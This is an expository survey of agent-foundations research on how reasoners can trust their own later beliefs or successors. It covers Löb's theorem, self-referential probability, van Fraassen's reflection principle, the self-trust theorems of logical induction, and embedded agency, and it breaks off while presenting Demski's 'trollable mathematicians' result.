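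By 2015 the partial solutions were precise enough for Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar to apply parametric polymorphism, by then called "model polymorphism", in the theorem prover HOL. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes assessments of that work. According to the workshop account, model polymorphism and a modified waterfall had both overcome the two standard problems, but researchers were still dissatisfied and had trouble saying why. The account offers further tests to clarify their complaint.

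In the notebook problem, an agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it down. A week later it reads the note and knows it must have proved the theorem, but for the usual reason it can't conclude that the theorem is true. Spohn would advise a forgetful person to believe her diary, but this agent can't take that advice. Weaver's rule for action, however, lets the agent act on the note as if it had the proof in front of it.

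In the imitation problem, an agent sees an exact copy of itself make the decision it now faces. It knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could save effort by copying the choice. Neither the original waterfall nor model polymorphism lets it do so. The account assumes that the copy worked out the answer without imitating anyone else, because some agent has to do the checking, just as some agent has to press the button in the procrastination paradox. A commenter pointed out that without this assumption, a reliable predictor could tell an agent that it was about to take some action, and the agent would infer that the action must be safe and take it for that reason alone.

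The successful constructions were also limited because, as MIRI notes, they apply to satisficers, agents that accept any action above some threshold, but not to agents that look for the best action available. Later work, such as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), extended tiling to several kinds of agents that maximize expected utility. Other researchers tried to get round Löb's theorem by replacing proof with probability.

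## Giving a theory probabilities about its own probabilities, 2013 to 2022

Löb's theorem applies to agents that rely on proof. At a MIRI workshop, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász instead studied a theory that assigns probabilities to its own sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. They saw this as a way around Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A language that could do so would contain the sentence "This sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. One is to define truth only in a separate, richer language. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, which leaves many useful sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones.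 Christiano and colleagues let such sentences have probabilities between 0 and 1.

### The probabilistic liar

The liar paradox has an analogue for probabilities. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at pretending, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. If her credence is 0.3, for example, she will get it, but if it is 0.8, she won't.

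The same thing happens in pure arithmetic. The technique that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem also produces a sentence π that arithmetic proves equivalent to "the probability of π is below 1/2". This is the probabilistic liar. It causes a contradiction for any agent who obeys the probability axioms and has exact knowledge of her own credences, meaning that she is certain of every true statement that a credence of hers is, or isn't, at least some number:

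- If her credence in π is at least 1/2, she is certain that it is. She is then certain that π is false, so her credence in π is 0.
- If her credence in π is below 1/2, she is certain that it is. She is then certain that π is true, so her credence in π is 1.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that someone in Alice's position should not believe that her promotion depends on her credence in this way. Campbell-Moore replies that this response won't work for π, because anyone who accepts basic arithmetic has to accept the equivalence. One could ban such sentences from the language, but the usual ways of doing this also exclude ordinary generalizations, such as "Artemisa is certain that Chris is unsure of something". A ban would also have to cover innocent remarks, such as a candidate saying "I don't have high credence in anything the next prime minister says today", which is a version of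 π if he wins.

### Certainty about intervals

Christiano and colleagues kept the probability axioms and gave up a little precision. They called an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it comes from weighting the possible models of the language, so that the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true. They then added a symbol P to the language to stand for the assignment itself. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

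if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why that paper doesn't also require the converse. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If the converse held too, P(G) would be less than 1 exactly when "P(G) < 1" had probability 1. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", P(G) would then be less than 1 exactly when it was equal to 1, which is a contradiction.

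Under the one-way principle, the probabilistic liar π, which is equivalent to "P(π) < 1/2", must have probability exactly 1/2. If P(π) were above 1/2, the assignment would give probability 1 to "P(π) > 1/2", so π would have probability 0. If P(π) were below 1/2, π would have probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, but P(π) = 1/2 is not, because 1/2 lies on the edge of both ranges and inside neither. The assignment gives probability 1 to "P(π) is between 0.499 and 0.501", and likewise for any narrower interval around 1/2, but it gives probability only 1/2 to "P(π) < 1/2". An agent with these credences can therefore know her credence in π as precisely as she likes, but not exactly.

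### Why such an assignment exists

The proof looks for an assignment that describes itself correctly.

1. Fix a theory T, such as ZFC. Consider the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every theorem of T. The average of any two members is also a member, and the set is compact, which here means that every sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member.
2. For each member Q, list every true statement of the form "Q(A) is strictly between a and b", writing the symbol P in place of Q. Let f(Q) be the set of members that give probability 1 to everything on this list.
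3. f(Q) is never empty. Take a model of T, interpret P in it as Q, and put all the weight on that model. The average of two members of f(Q) is also in f(Q).
4. Suppose the assignments Q1, Q2, … converge to Q, and R1, R2, … converge to R, with each Rn in f(Qn). If Q(A) is strictly between a and b, then so is Qn(A) once n is large enough. From then on Rn gives that statement probability 1, so R does too. Hence R is in f(Q).
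5. Under these conditions, a theorem of the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some assignment P is a member of f(P). This P satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 4 depends on the strict inequalities and would fail for intervals that include their endpoints. For example, the values 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on are all greater than 1/2, but they converge to 1/2, which satisfies "at most 1/2".

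The theorem guarantees at least one such assignment but doesn't select one. Campbell-Moore describes a yoga student who will manage a handstand if and only if her credence that she will manage it is at least 1/2. The reflection principle allows that credence to be 0 or 1, and either would turn out to be correct.

### What the assignment lacks

The assignment satisfies the reflection principle but can't give probability 1 to the general claim that it does. If it did, it would also give probability 1 to anything that follows from that claim and its own coherence. One consequence is that P(G) = 1, where G is again equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were lower, the principle would make "P(G) < 1" certain, which would raise P(G) to 1. The assignment would therefore be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. But then the principle would make "P(G) < 1" certain, so P(G) would also be 1, which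 is a contradiction. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that the assignment can't give any probability above 0 to its coherence and its reflection principle taken together. It therefore can't start with a small probability for the principle and build up trust by conditionalizing on it.

The "small loss of precision" also has an odd mathematical consequence. P(G) is 1, so the assignment gives probability 1 to P(G) being above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. It also gives probability 1 to G, and therefore to P(G) being below 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that the assignment gives all its weight to non-standard models, in which some numbers fall short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, and none to the ordinary natural numbers. The conclusion depends on countable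 additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up in the usual way. The post also constructs a measure that is not countably additive, satisfies a version of the reflection principle and gives all its weight to standard models.

No computer could calculate the assignment, because it gives probability 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes, and no program can separate those two groups in general. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that even basic arithmetic can prove the output of any computation that eventually stops, so a coherent assignment must give that output probability 1 however long the computation takes.

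Later work has partly overcome the computational obstacle by settling for limit computability, in which a program keeps revising its estimates so that they converge but gives no bound on how far they are from the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs probabilities over arithmetic that are limit-computable under a weakened definition of probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) obtains a similar result for players who must form beliefs about one another's strategies. It uses reflective oracles, a descendant of the 2013 construction, to give all the players mutually consistent beliefs. The logical inductors of *Logical Induction* (2016) are computable outright, and the probabilities they assign to liar-like sentences converge to the threshold in each sentence.

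The 2013 principle is also of limited use to an agent that must rely on its successors, because it covers only the current values of the probability assignment. Extending it to successors can bring back the procrastination paradox. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an oracle can consistently report that someone will eventually press the button even though no agent ever does.

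### Van Fraassen's principle in the same language

When the later time is the present, van Fraassen's conditional form becomes P(A | P(A) = x) = x, which the 2013 assignment comes close to satisfying. If P(A) is 0.7, the assignment gives probability 1 to "P(A) is between 0.6 and 0.8", so conditional on that sentence, A still has probability 0.7, which is within the interval. It gives probability 0 to "P(A) is between 0.1 and 0.2", so the principle doesn't apply to that supposition. A version stated with intervals can fail only if P(A) is exactly at an endpoint. It does fail for the probabilistic liar π, which has probability 1 conditional on "P(π) < 1/2", a sentence that itself has probability 1/2.

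Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb's *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) examined what happens if such principles are axioms that a rational agent must be certain of. "Type-free" means that one notion of probability applies to every sentence, including sentences about probability. Their basic system combines arithmetic with the usual rules for adding probabilities and with necessitation, the rule that if the system proves A, it also proves that A has probability 1. The system doesn't assume that whatever has probability 1 is true. That assumption would produce a contradiction when combined with necessitation.

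Van Fraassen called the same-time principle "uncontroversial" in 1995, but Cieśliński and colleagues proved that it contradicts their axioms. Their proof again uses G. If "P(G) = 1" had positive probability, the principle would require G to have probability 1 conditional on that sentence. But G is false if P(G) = 1, so the conditional probability is 0. The system therefore proves that "P(G) = 1" has probability 0. Since "P(G) = 1" is equivalent to "G is false", the system also proves that P(G) = 1. By necessitation, "P(G) = 1" then has probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

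The table shows the results of adding several related principles to the basic system as axioms. As before, P0 and P1 are an agent's present and later credences.

| Principle, for every sentence A | Result |
|---|---|
| If P(A) = 1, then P("P(A) = 1") = 1 | Contradiction |
| If P(A) < 1, then P("P(A) < 1") = 1 | Contradiction |
| If P("P(A) < 1") = 1, then P(A) < 1 | Contradiction |
| If P("P(A) = 1") = 1, then P(A) = 1 | Consistent |
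| P(A given P(A) = x) = x | Contradiction |
| P0(A given that P1(A) is from a to b) is from a to b | Contradiction |
| P0(A given P1(A) = x) = x | An agent whose credences won't change can't be certain of this |

Most of these contradictions depend on necessitation. Cieśliński and colleagues note that the first principle might still be true of some agent's credences, even though no agent can be certain of it as a general law. The same applies to the 2013 assignment and its own reflection principle.

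The last row is van Fraassen's original principle. The result comes from *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (2024), the published version of the paper. The consequence is strange because someone who expects no new evidence, drugs or memory lapses overnight would seem to be the easiest case for reflection.

Alice's case shows the source of the difficulty. Suppose her boss will decide tomorrow whether to promote her, based on her credence then that she will be promoted. Conditional on that credence being 0.3, she should now be certain that she will be promoted, and conditional on its being 0.8, she should be certain that she won't. Conditional on her later credence being x, her credence now should never be x. She can therefore satisfy van Fraassen's principle only by giving probability 0 to every exact value of her later credence, in which case the principle never applies.

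A version with thresholds closes this loophole. Campbell-Moore proved that nobody can defer to a source on every sentence if deference means having a credence of at least 1/2 on the supposition that the source's credence is at least 1/2, and below 1/2 on the supposition that the source's is below 1/2. The requirement fails for a sentence that is true exactly when the source's credence in it is below 1/2, because the first supposition implies that the sentence is false and the second implies that it is true. Total trust fails here too, since it includes similar threshold conditions.

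Unlike in the earlier counterexamples, the later self's memory and judgement can be sound here. The difference is that her credence affects whether she gets the promotion. The proof that conditionalizers satisfy reflection is still valid, but Alice can't meet its assumptions. Any evidence that fixed her later credence would also settle whether she gets the promotion, so conditionalizing would have to give her a credence of 0 or 1, and either would be wrong.

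One response is to stop requiring a precise credence. Campbell-Moore makes the principle of exact self-knowledge consistent by requiring an agent to be certain only of the true claims about her credences, using a theory of truth in which some sentences are neither true nor false. *How to express self-referential probability* develops this approach, and assigns some sentences only the whole range from 0 to 1 as their probability. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about the probabilistic liar. Either response seems reasonable for Alice, though neither determines how she should bet on her promotion.

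### Two meanings of "reflection"

In logic, a reflection principle for a theory T is a statement that T is sound. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) distinguishes a local form, "if T proves S, then S", from a uniform form that covers a whole class of sentences at once. A theory can state the uniform form only if it can define truth for that class, and Tarski's theorem limits the classes for which it can. An agent that trusts its successor's proofs relies on reflection in this sense, whereas van Fraassen's reflection principle concerns a person's trust in her later credences.

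Both kinds of principle let someone infer A from "this source accepts A" without checking the source's reasons. Both can also fail when a sentence refers to whether the source accepts it. But the reasons for doubting them usually differ. If T is sound, its reflection principle is true even though T can't prove it. Following van Fraassen's principle can be a mistake when the later self has taken a drug, even if no sentence refers to itself.

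Cieśliński and colleagues also considered a principle that combines the two: if the system proves A, then A has probability 1. Necessitation already guarantees this case by case, but no consistent extension of their system can prove it in general. The system proves that 0 = 1 has probability 0, so with the general principle it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if the system is consistent.

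They left open whether a consistent system could prove a conditional version, which says that A has probability 1 given that the system proves A, whenever that supposition has positive probability. This is van Fraassen's principle with "the system proves A" in place of "my later credence in A is 1". Since 0 = 1 can't have probability 1 on any such supposition, the system must give probability 0 to ever proving 0 = 1. It would then be certain of its own consistency without having proved it.

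## How logical inductors come to trust their later beliefs, 2016 to 2017

The probabilities Christiano and colleagues constructed in 2013 give every theorem probability 1 from the outset, so they can't describe someone who is still working out what follows from what. In *Logical Induction*, Scott Garrabrant and four other researchers at MIRI found a computable way for such a reasoner to assign credences to mathematical sentences and revise them day by day. They proved that these credences come to satisfy approximate versions of the reflection principle.

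### Uncertainty that thinking can reduce

Someone who knows exactly which program a computer is running can still be unsure what it will print. The program's input may depend on a coin toss she didn't see, so she has to look at the coin. But if the program prints "odd" or "even" according to the 87,653rd digit of π, she already has all the information she needs, and her uncertainty is purely logical.

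The probability axioms rule out this uncertainty. Let S be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If S is true, it follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as every mathematical truth does, so she must be at least as confident in S as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If S is false, her credence in it must be 0.

The basic proof that conditionalizers satisfy reflection therefore doesn't help her. If she obeys the axioms, her credence in S is already 0 or 1, and thinking can never change it. If she doesn't, the proof fails, because her credence in S need not equal the average of her credences in S given the possible results of her thinking. She may not even be able to list those results, since finding out which ones are possible may take as much thought as answering the question. Skyrms's black-box learning covers people in her position, but it only defines what endorsing her later credence would be and gives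 her no reason to think she should endorse it.

The usual sure-loss standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing power. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who lacks a logical fact that he knows. If the reasoner is 50% confident that a digit she has not calculated is odd, and the bookmaker has calculated that it is, he can buy a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if the digit is odd. She is certain to lose, because the digit could not have been different. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker standard that a limited reasoner could meet. The MIRI researchers proposed counting only losses to bettors whose own computing power is limited.

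### A market in sentences

The logical induction criterion treats credences as prices in a market. Each day, a market maker posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone may buy or sell shares at the posted prices. Pn(S) is the price of S on day n, which is also the market maker's credence in S.

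A slow theorem prover, called a deductive process, settles the bets. By day n it has output a finite list of sentences, and it never removes one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

The market maker faces a large collection of traders. Each day a trader submits a strategy, which is a rule that turns the prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy and sell. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write down its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It doesn't have to estimate whether a sentence is true. For example, a trader could compare the prices of S and "not not S", buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

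A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorem prover's list so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and the theorem prover publishes the sentence on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day has $9.50 at risk on day 19. From day 20, all its shares are certainly worth $1 each and it gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

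Traders can also profit from sentences that the theorem prover never proves or disproves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, spending $5. If the theorem prover publishes "A or B", the twenty shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B has a proof.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Andrew Critch, one of the five researchers, summarized the condition in slides for a 2016 talk, also called *Logical Induction*: if a trader's possible losses are bounded, so are its possible gains. The main difference from the older sure-loss arguments is that traders may still make some money. In those arguments, one guaranteed loss was enough to show that an agent was irrational.

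The proof that logical inductors exist starts with a single trader and a rule for adjusting prices. The rule raises the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowers the price of each one it would sell. Since the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the trader trades at all, it can only buy shares for $1 or sell them for $0, and neither can earn it anything. A computer can find prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most $1 in total.

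The algorithm merges all the efficient traders into one. It adds a new trader to the mixture each day, limits how much each can lose, and gives less weight to later ones. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the mixture would too. But the mixture never gains more than $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What the prices learn

Each price converges to a limit. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could exploit the market by forever buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one. The trader must never hold more than a fixed number of shares. If it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, it might profit every time, but its possible losses would also grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

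Most of the other results concern lists of sentences S1, S2, S3 and so on, in which an efficient program can write down Sn by day n. In his slides, Critch describes such sentences as "easy to state, hard to verify". In one of his examples, sentence n says that it itself has no proof of at most f(n) characters, where f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. If arithmetic is consistent, each sentence n is true and has a proof, but its shortest proof has more than f(n) characters.

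For every efficiently computable list of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n increases. If the price stayed below 95 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait for the theorem prover to publish that theorem, and then buy another. It would gain at least 5 cents each time and never risk more than $1. *Logical Induction* compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

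The inductor's prices are the outputs of a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. By a result called introspection, the inductor comes to know its current prices approximately. Its price for the sentence "Pn(Sn) is in this interval" approaches $1 if Pn(Sn) is clearly inside the interval and $0 if it is clearly outside. In the long run, the inductor comes close to the 2013 assignment's certainty about intervals, and unlike that assignment, it is computable.

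This result holds even when sentences refer to their own prices. Suppose sentence n says that its own price on day n will be below 80 cents. If the price is 75 cents, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 25 cents. If the price is 85 cents, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share gains 85 cents. The price therefore approaches 80 cents, coming so close that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below.

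### Four theorems about later credences

The theorems on self-trust compare the inductor's credences on day n with its credences on a later day f(n). The function f must be a deferral function, which means that f(n) is always greater than n and that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The wait can be one day, 2ⁿ days, or much longer. The condition on computing time ensures that an efficient trader has time on day f(n) to work out that the question from day n is due. Below, m stands for f(n).

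The theorems also use expected values. Let Xn be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the theory defines uniquely, such as the output of a program. On day n, the inductor's expectation En(Xn) is the average price of the n sentences "Xn is greater than 0", "Xn is greater than 1/n" and so on, up to "Xn is greater than (n − 1)/n". For example, if the four prices on day 4 are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is 2.4/4 = 0.6.

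The opening theorem, Expected Future Expectations, is

En(Xn) ≈ En(Em(Xn)),

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides approaches 0 as n increases. On the right-hand side, Em(Xn) is a description of a calculation that the inductor will carry out on day m. Nobody has to know the result on day n. The theorem is an approximate version of Goldstein's condition that a present prevision must equal the present prevision of the later one.

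No Expected Net Update applies this to credences:

Pn(Sn) ≈ En(Pm(Sn)).

This is an approximate version of the expectation form, which even the prankster's victim satisfied, although her later credences were reversed.

No Expected Net Update under Conditionals excludes reversals of that kind. It adds a weight wm, between 0 and 1, which can depend on all the prices up to day m as long as it varies continuously with them:

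En(Xn × wm) ≈ En(Em(Xn) × wm).

The weight sets the stakes of a bet, so the bet is void at a weight of 0, has half stakes at 0.5, and has full stakes at 1. Van Fraassen derived the conditional form from a bet that was void unless the later credence took a certain value, and this theorem covers smoothed versions of such bets.

The last theorem, Self-Trust, uses a particular weight, the continuous threshold indicator. For a threshold p and a small width d, the weight is

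- 0 if the later credence is p or less
- 1 if the later credence is more than p + d
- (later credence − p)/d in between.

With a threshold of 0.7 and a width of 0.01, a later credence of 0.705 has a weight of 0.5, and one of 0.72 has a weight of 1. Write [Sn] for the quantity that is 1 if Sn is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is then

En([Sn] × wm) ≳ p × En(wm),

where ≳ means that any amount by which the left-hand side falls short approaches 0. Both the threshold and the width may change from day to day.

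Self-Trust follows from the previous theorem. The weight is above 0 only when the later credence is above p, so the later credence times the weight is at least p times the weight. By the theorem, the inductor's expectation of [Sn] times the weight is approximately its expectation of the later credence times the weight, so both are at least about p × En(wm).

For example, suppose p is 0.9 and the inductor's expectation of the weight is 0.3. A ticket that pays $1 times the weight if Sn is true must then be worth at least about 27 cents. Dividing by 0.3 gives a credence in Sn of at least about 0.9, on the supposition that the later credence will be above 0.9. The inductor's unconditional credence in Sn may be much lower. Self-Trust has the same threshold form as total trust, but it is approximate and applies to credences in sentences rather than to every quantity.

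### The trades that enforce trust

Goldstein's bookmaker exploited an agent whose credence differed from her expectation of her later credence, and a trader can do much the same to the market maker. Suppose that on infinitely many days n, a share in Sn costs 40 cents, while a contract that pays whatever Sn costs on day m sells for 50 cents. A trader can assemble this contract from shares in sentences like "the price of Sn on day m will be above 0.3". The trader buys the share in Sn, sells the contract, and keeps the 10 cent difference.

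On day m the trader sells the share and buys back the contract. If the two then have the same price, the trader keeps its 10 cents, whatever that price is. By repeating this trade and limiting how many are open at once, the trader can make unbounded gains while risking only a bounded loss.

It remains to show that the share and the contract will cost about the same on day m. Suppose a share in Sn then costs 62 cents but the contract costs only 55. The contract is worth 62 cents, and the theorem prover will eventually confirm this by running the program that sets the prices. A different trader could buy the contract for 55 cents and wait. If such gaps kept occurring, this trader would exploit the market, so the gaps must shrink to zero.

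The formal proofs have the same two stages. The first uses introspection to show that the inductor values its current expectations correctly on day m. The second uses the preemptive learning theorem. Roughly, if the inductor will always eventually raise its price for Sn to some level, it learns to do so by day n. With weights, the trader makes the same trades at stakes that depend on the prices on day m.

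Neither trader needs to know anything about Sn, because both profit only from inconsistencies between the inductor's prices. This is why an inductor can satisfy these theorems on questions that neither it nor any trader can yet answer.

Löb's theorem limits only what a theory can prove, so it doesn't block Self-Trust, which constrains the inductor's prices without letting the theorem prover prove anything new. The inductor's confidence in arithmetic, the theorem prover's own theory, is similarly limited. For any computable function f, its price on day n for "arithmetic yields no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches $1. But its credence that arithmetic is consistent at every length approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, because if arithmetic is sound, it can neither prove nor refute this claim.

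### A sentence about its own later credence

The weight in the Self-Trust theorem has to be continuous because of sentences like Alice's "I will be promoted". Let Sn be the sentence "on day m, the inductor's credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". By day m, the inductor's credence in Sn will be extremely close to 0.5, for the same reason that the price of the 80-cent sentence approached 80 cents. Its credence on day n is also about 0.5, by No Expected Net Update.

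The inductor's conditional credences on day n depend on how precisely the supposition specifies the later credence.

| Supposed credence on day m | Is the sentence true? | Credence on day n, given the supposition |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | No | Near 0 |
| 0.5 or more | No | Near 0 |
| Below 0.5 | Yes | Near 1 |
| Between 0.49 and 0.51 | Could be either | About 0.5 |

The conditional form of the reflection principle requires a credence of 0.5 in the top row, but the right answer there is 0. The inductor departs from the principle only where the supposition reveals the answer, as it does in the top row, so it matches the principle in the bottom row.

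Self-Trust would be false if its weight had a sharp threshold, equal to 1 when the later credence is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The sentence is true exactly when the inductor's later credence in it is below 0.5, so the weight would be 1 exactly when the sentence is false. On day n, the inductor's credence that the weight will be 1 is therefore about 0.5. The sharp version would then require a credence of at least about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that the sentence is true and the later credence is at least 0.5. Both can't hold at once, and the inductor's credence that they do approaches 0.

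The continuous version still holds. If the threshold is 0.49 and the width is 0.005, a later credence very near 0.5 has a weight of 1. The theorem then requires a credence of at least about 0.49 in the sentence, which the inductor satisfies with a credence of about 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5, the later credence will exceed it by too little to give the bet noticeable weight. Both sides of the inequality are then close to 0, so the theorem holds but requires almost nothing.

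The market also could not exist if traders had exact access to prices. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and the trader gains 51 cents by buying. If the price is 50 cents, the sentence is false and the trader gains 50 cents by selling. The trader profits in the same way at every other price, so the market maker has no price to post that would prevent it. If a trader's orders vary continuously with the price, it cannot switch from buying to selling without reaching a price at which it does neither, and the market maker can post that price.

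Campbell-Moore's proof that nobody can defer to a source on every sentence relies on the difference between a credence of exactly 1/2 and one just below it. The proof doesn't apply to Self-Trust, which doesn't distinguish between the two. This seems a minor loss, since a person can rarely tell whether she is 50% or 49.999% confident of something.

### Whether the later credences deserve trust

An inductor's credences on two different days could agree and both be badly wrong, but other theorems in *Logical Induction* give some reason to trust the later ones. One covers any efficiently computable list of sentences that the theorem prover will eventually prove or disprove. Among the sentences to which the inductor gave a credence of about 80% when they came up, the proportion that are true converges to about 80%, if it converges at all. If it converged to 90% instead, a trader could profit without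 limit by buying shares in all of those sentences.

The inductor also learns to rely on frequencies when it has no better way to predict. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor's credence that a given distant digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

This kind of reliability is compatible with long runs of bad luck. One example is a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block says that the same digit of π is even, and that digit is too far out for anyone to calculate in time. A good reasoner should give each sentence a credence of 50%. But if the digit for the block of a billion sentences turns out to be even, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that block will be true. The reasoner will then look badly calibrated, even though its credences were the best available.

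The inductor's later credences therefore deserve trust in the limited sense that no efficient method could keep making money from their errors, though someone with far more computing power could. The classical results offered less, because they assumed that the agent would respond correctly to her evidence. Logical induction replaces that assumption with a condition on bets, and the researchers found an algorithm that meets it.

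### Where the trust stops

All four theorems describe what happens as n approaches infinity and give no bound on when the approximation becomes good. No program can predict how long the price of each provable sentence will take to settle near $1. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin of error and name a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1. One could then test whether any given sentence has a proof by running two searches side by side, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day after the named one when the price is outside that margin. If the sentence has no proof, its price approaches a limit below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always end, but no program can decide for every sentence whether it has a proof.

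A logical inductor can also have arbitrarily bad prices for any finite number of days. If we change its prices on day 23 so that every sentence is priced at 0, including "1 + 1 = 2", the resulting sequence of prices is still a logical inductor. Traders can make a lot of money that day, but only a finite amount, so none of them exploits the market. The theorems therefore give the inductor no reason on day 22 to trust its credences on day 23. Nor does an asymptotic guarantee help a person decide whether to sleep on a particular question, because it doesn't cover any single night.

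The guarantees apply only to lists of sentences that an efficient program can write down. A single question can count as a list that repeats the same sentence every day, but then the theorems add little, because the sentence's price converges anyway.

Self-Trust is also uninformative when the inductor becomes almost certain that its later credence won't pass the threshold. As the expected weight approaches 0, both sides of the inequality do too, so the inequality can hold even if the inductor's conditional credence in the sentence is far below p.

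The later credences in these theorems are the outputs of a fixed program, which the theorem prover's theory can describe exactly. An agent that thinks someone might tamper with its program before day m can't assume that its actual credences will be the ones the original program would produce. The theorems therefore don't imply that Christensen's drug taker should trust her later belief that she can fly. They also cover only an inductor's trust in its own later credences, not its trust in a different inductor.

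The algorithm is far too slow to use, and *Logical Induction* presents it as a theoretical ideal. It has no method for choosing which questions to work on, so it can't focus on one that matters for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues say the criterion captures only "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts.

The theorems also do not cover goals. An inductor has credences but no preferences, so an agent that used one would need another source for its goals, and those could change while its credences remained trustworthy. If the Sirens' song changed only what Ulysses wanted and left his beliefs about the rocks accurate, he could trust all his future credences and would still need to be tied to the mast.

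## From a later self to a different reasoner, 2018 to 2026

A logical inductor trusts only the later outputs of its own program. People also delegate questions to colleagues, institutions and machines, and an agent that rewrites itself often enough may end up with a successor very unlike itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey first published in 2018, treats all of these as forms of one problem.

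### One problem of delegation

Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and nothing in it can change how he thinks. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. The world is bigger than she is, so she can't model all of it in detail. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can change herself and other things can change her.

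Most theories of rational choice describe Alexei, who can assume he will be the same agent tomorrow. For Emmy, tomorrow's self is part of the environment that today's actions affect. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from preserving one's goals over time. They treat learning as another case of the same problem. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses detailed enough to include the truth, but Emmy cannot hold such a list. She has to change her mind in some other way, and as a result her actions on Monday may work against her actions on Tuesday.

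Total trust can apply to a separate delegate as well as to a later self, because it compares two sets of credences regardless of whose they are. The Self-Trust theorem doesn't carry over, because its proof depends on trades within a single market, and one inductor's prices need not match another's. A separate delegate also has to acquire the goals that a later self usually inherits, a problem that Demski and Garrabrant call value loading.

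### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

One reasoner can influence another by choosing what to show her. Imagine a mathematician whose credences in sentences of arithmetic obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A computer could calculate these credences, and none of them rules out a theorem. Whenever someone shows her that a sentence has a proof, she conditionalizes on that sentence. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that a person who chooses which theorems she sees can push her credence in an unsettled claim as low or as high as he likes, without telling her anything false. The simplest version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's:

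1. Let A be the claim. The troll finds a theorem B that she considers at most 50% likely if A is true.
2. Since B is a theorem, "if A, then B" is a theorem too. He shows her this one and keeps B to himself.
3. She rules out the possibilities in which A is true and B is false, but none of those in which A is false. The odds of A fall by at least half.

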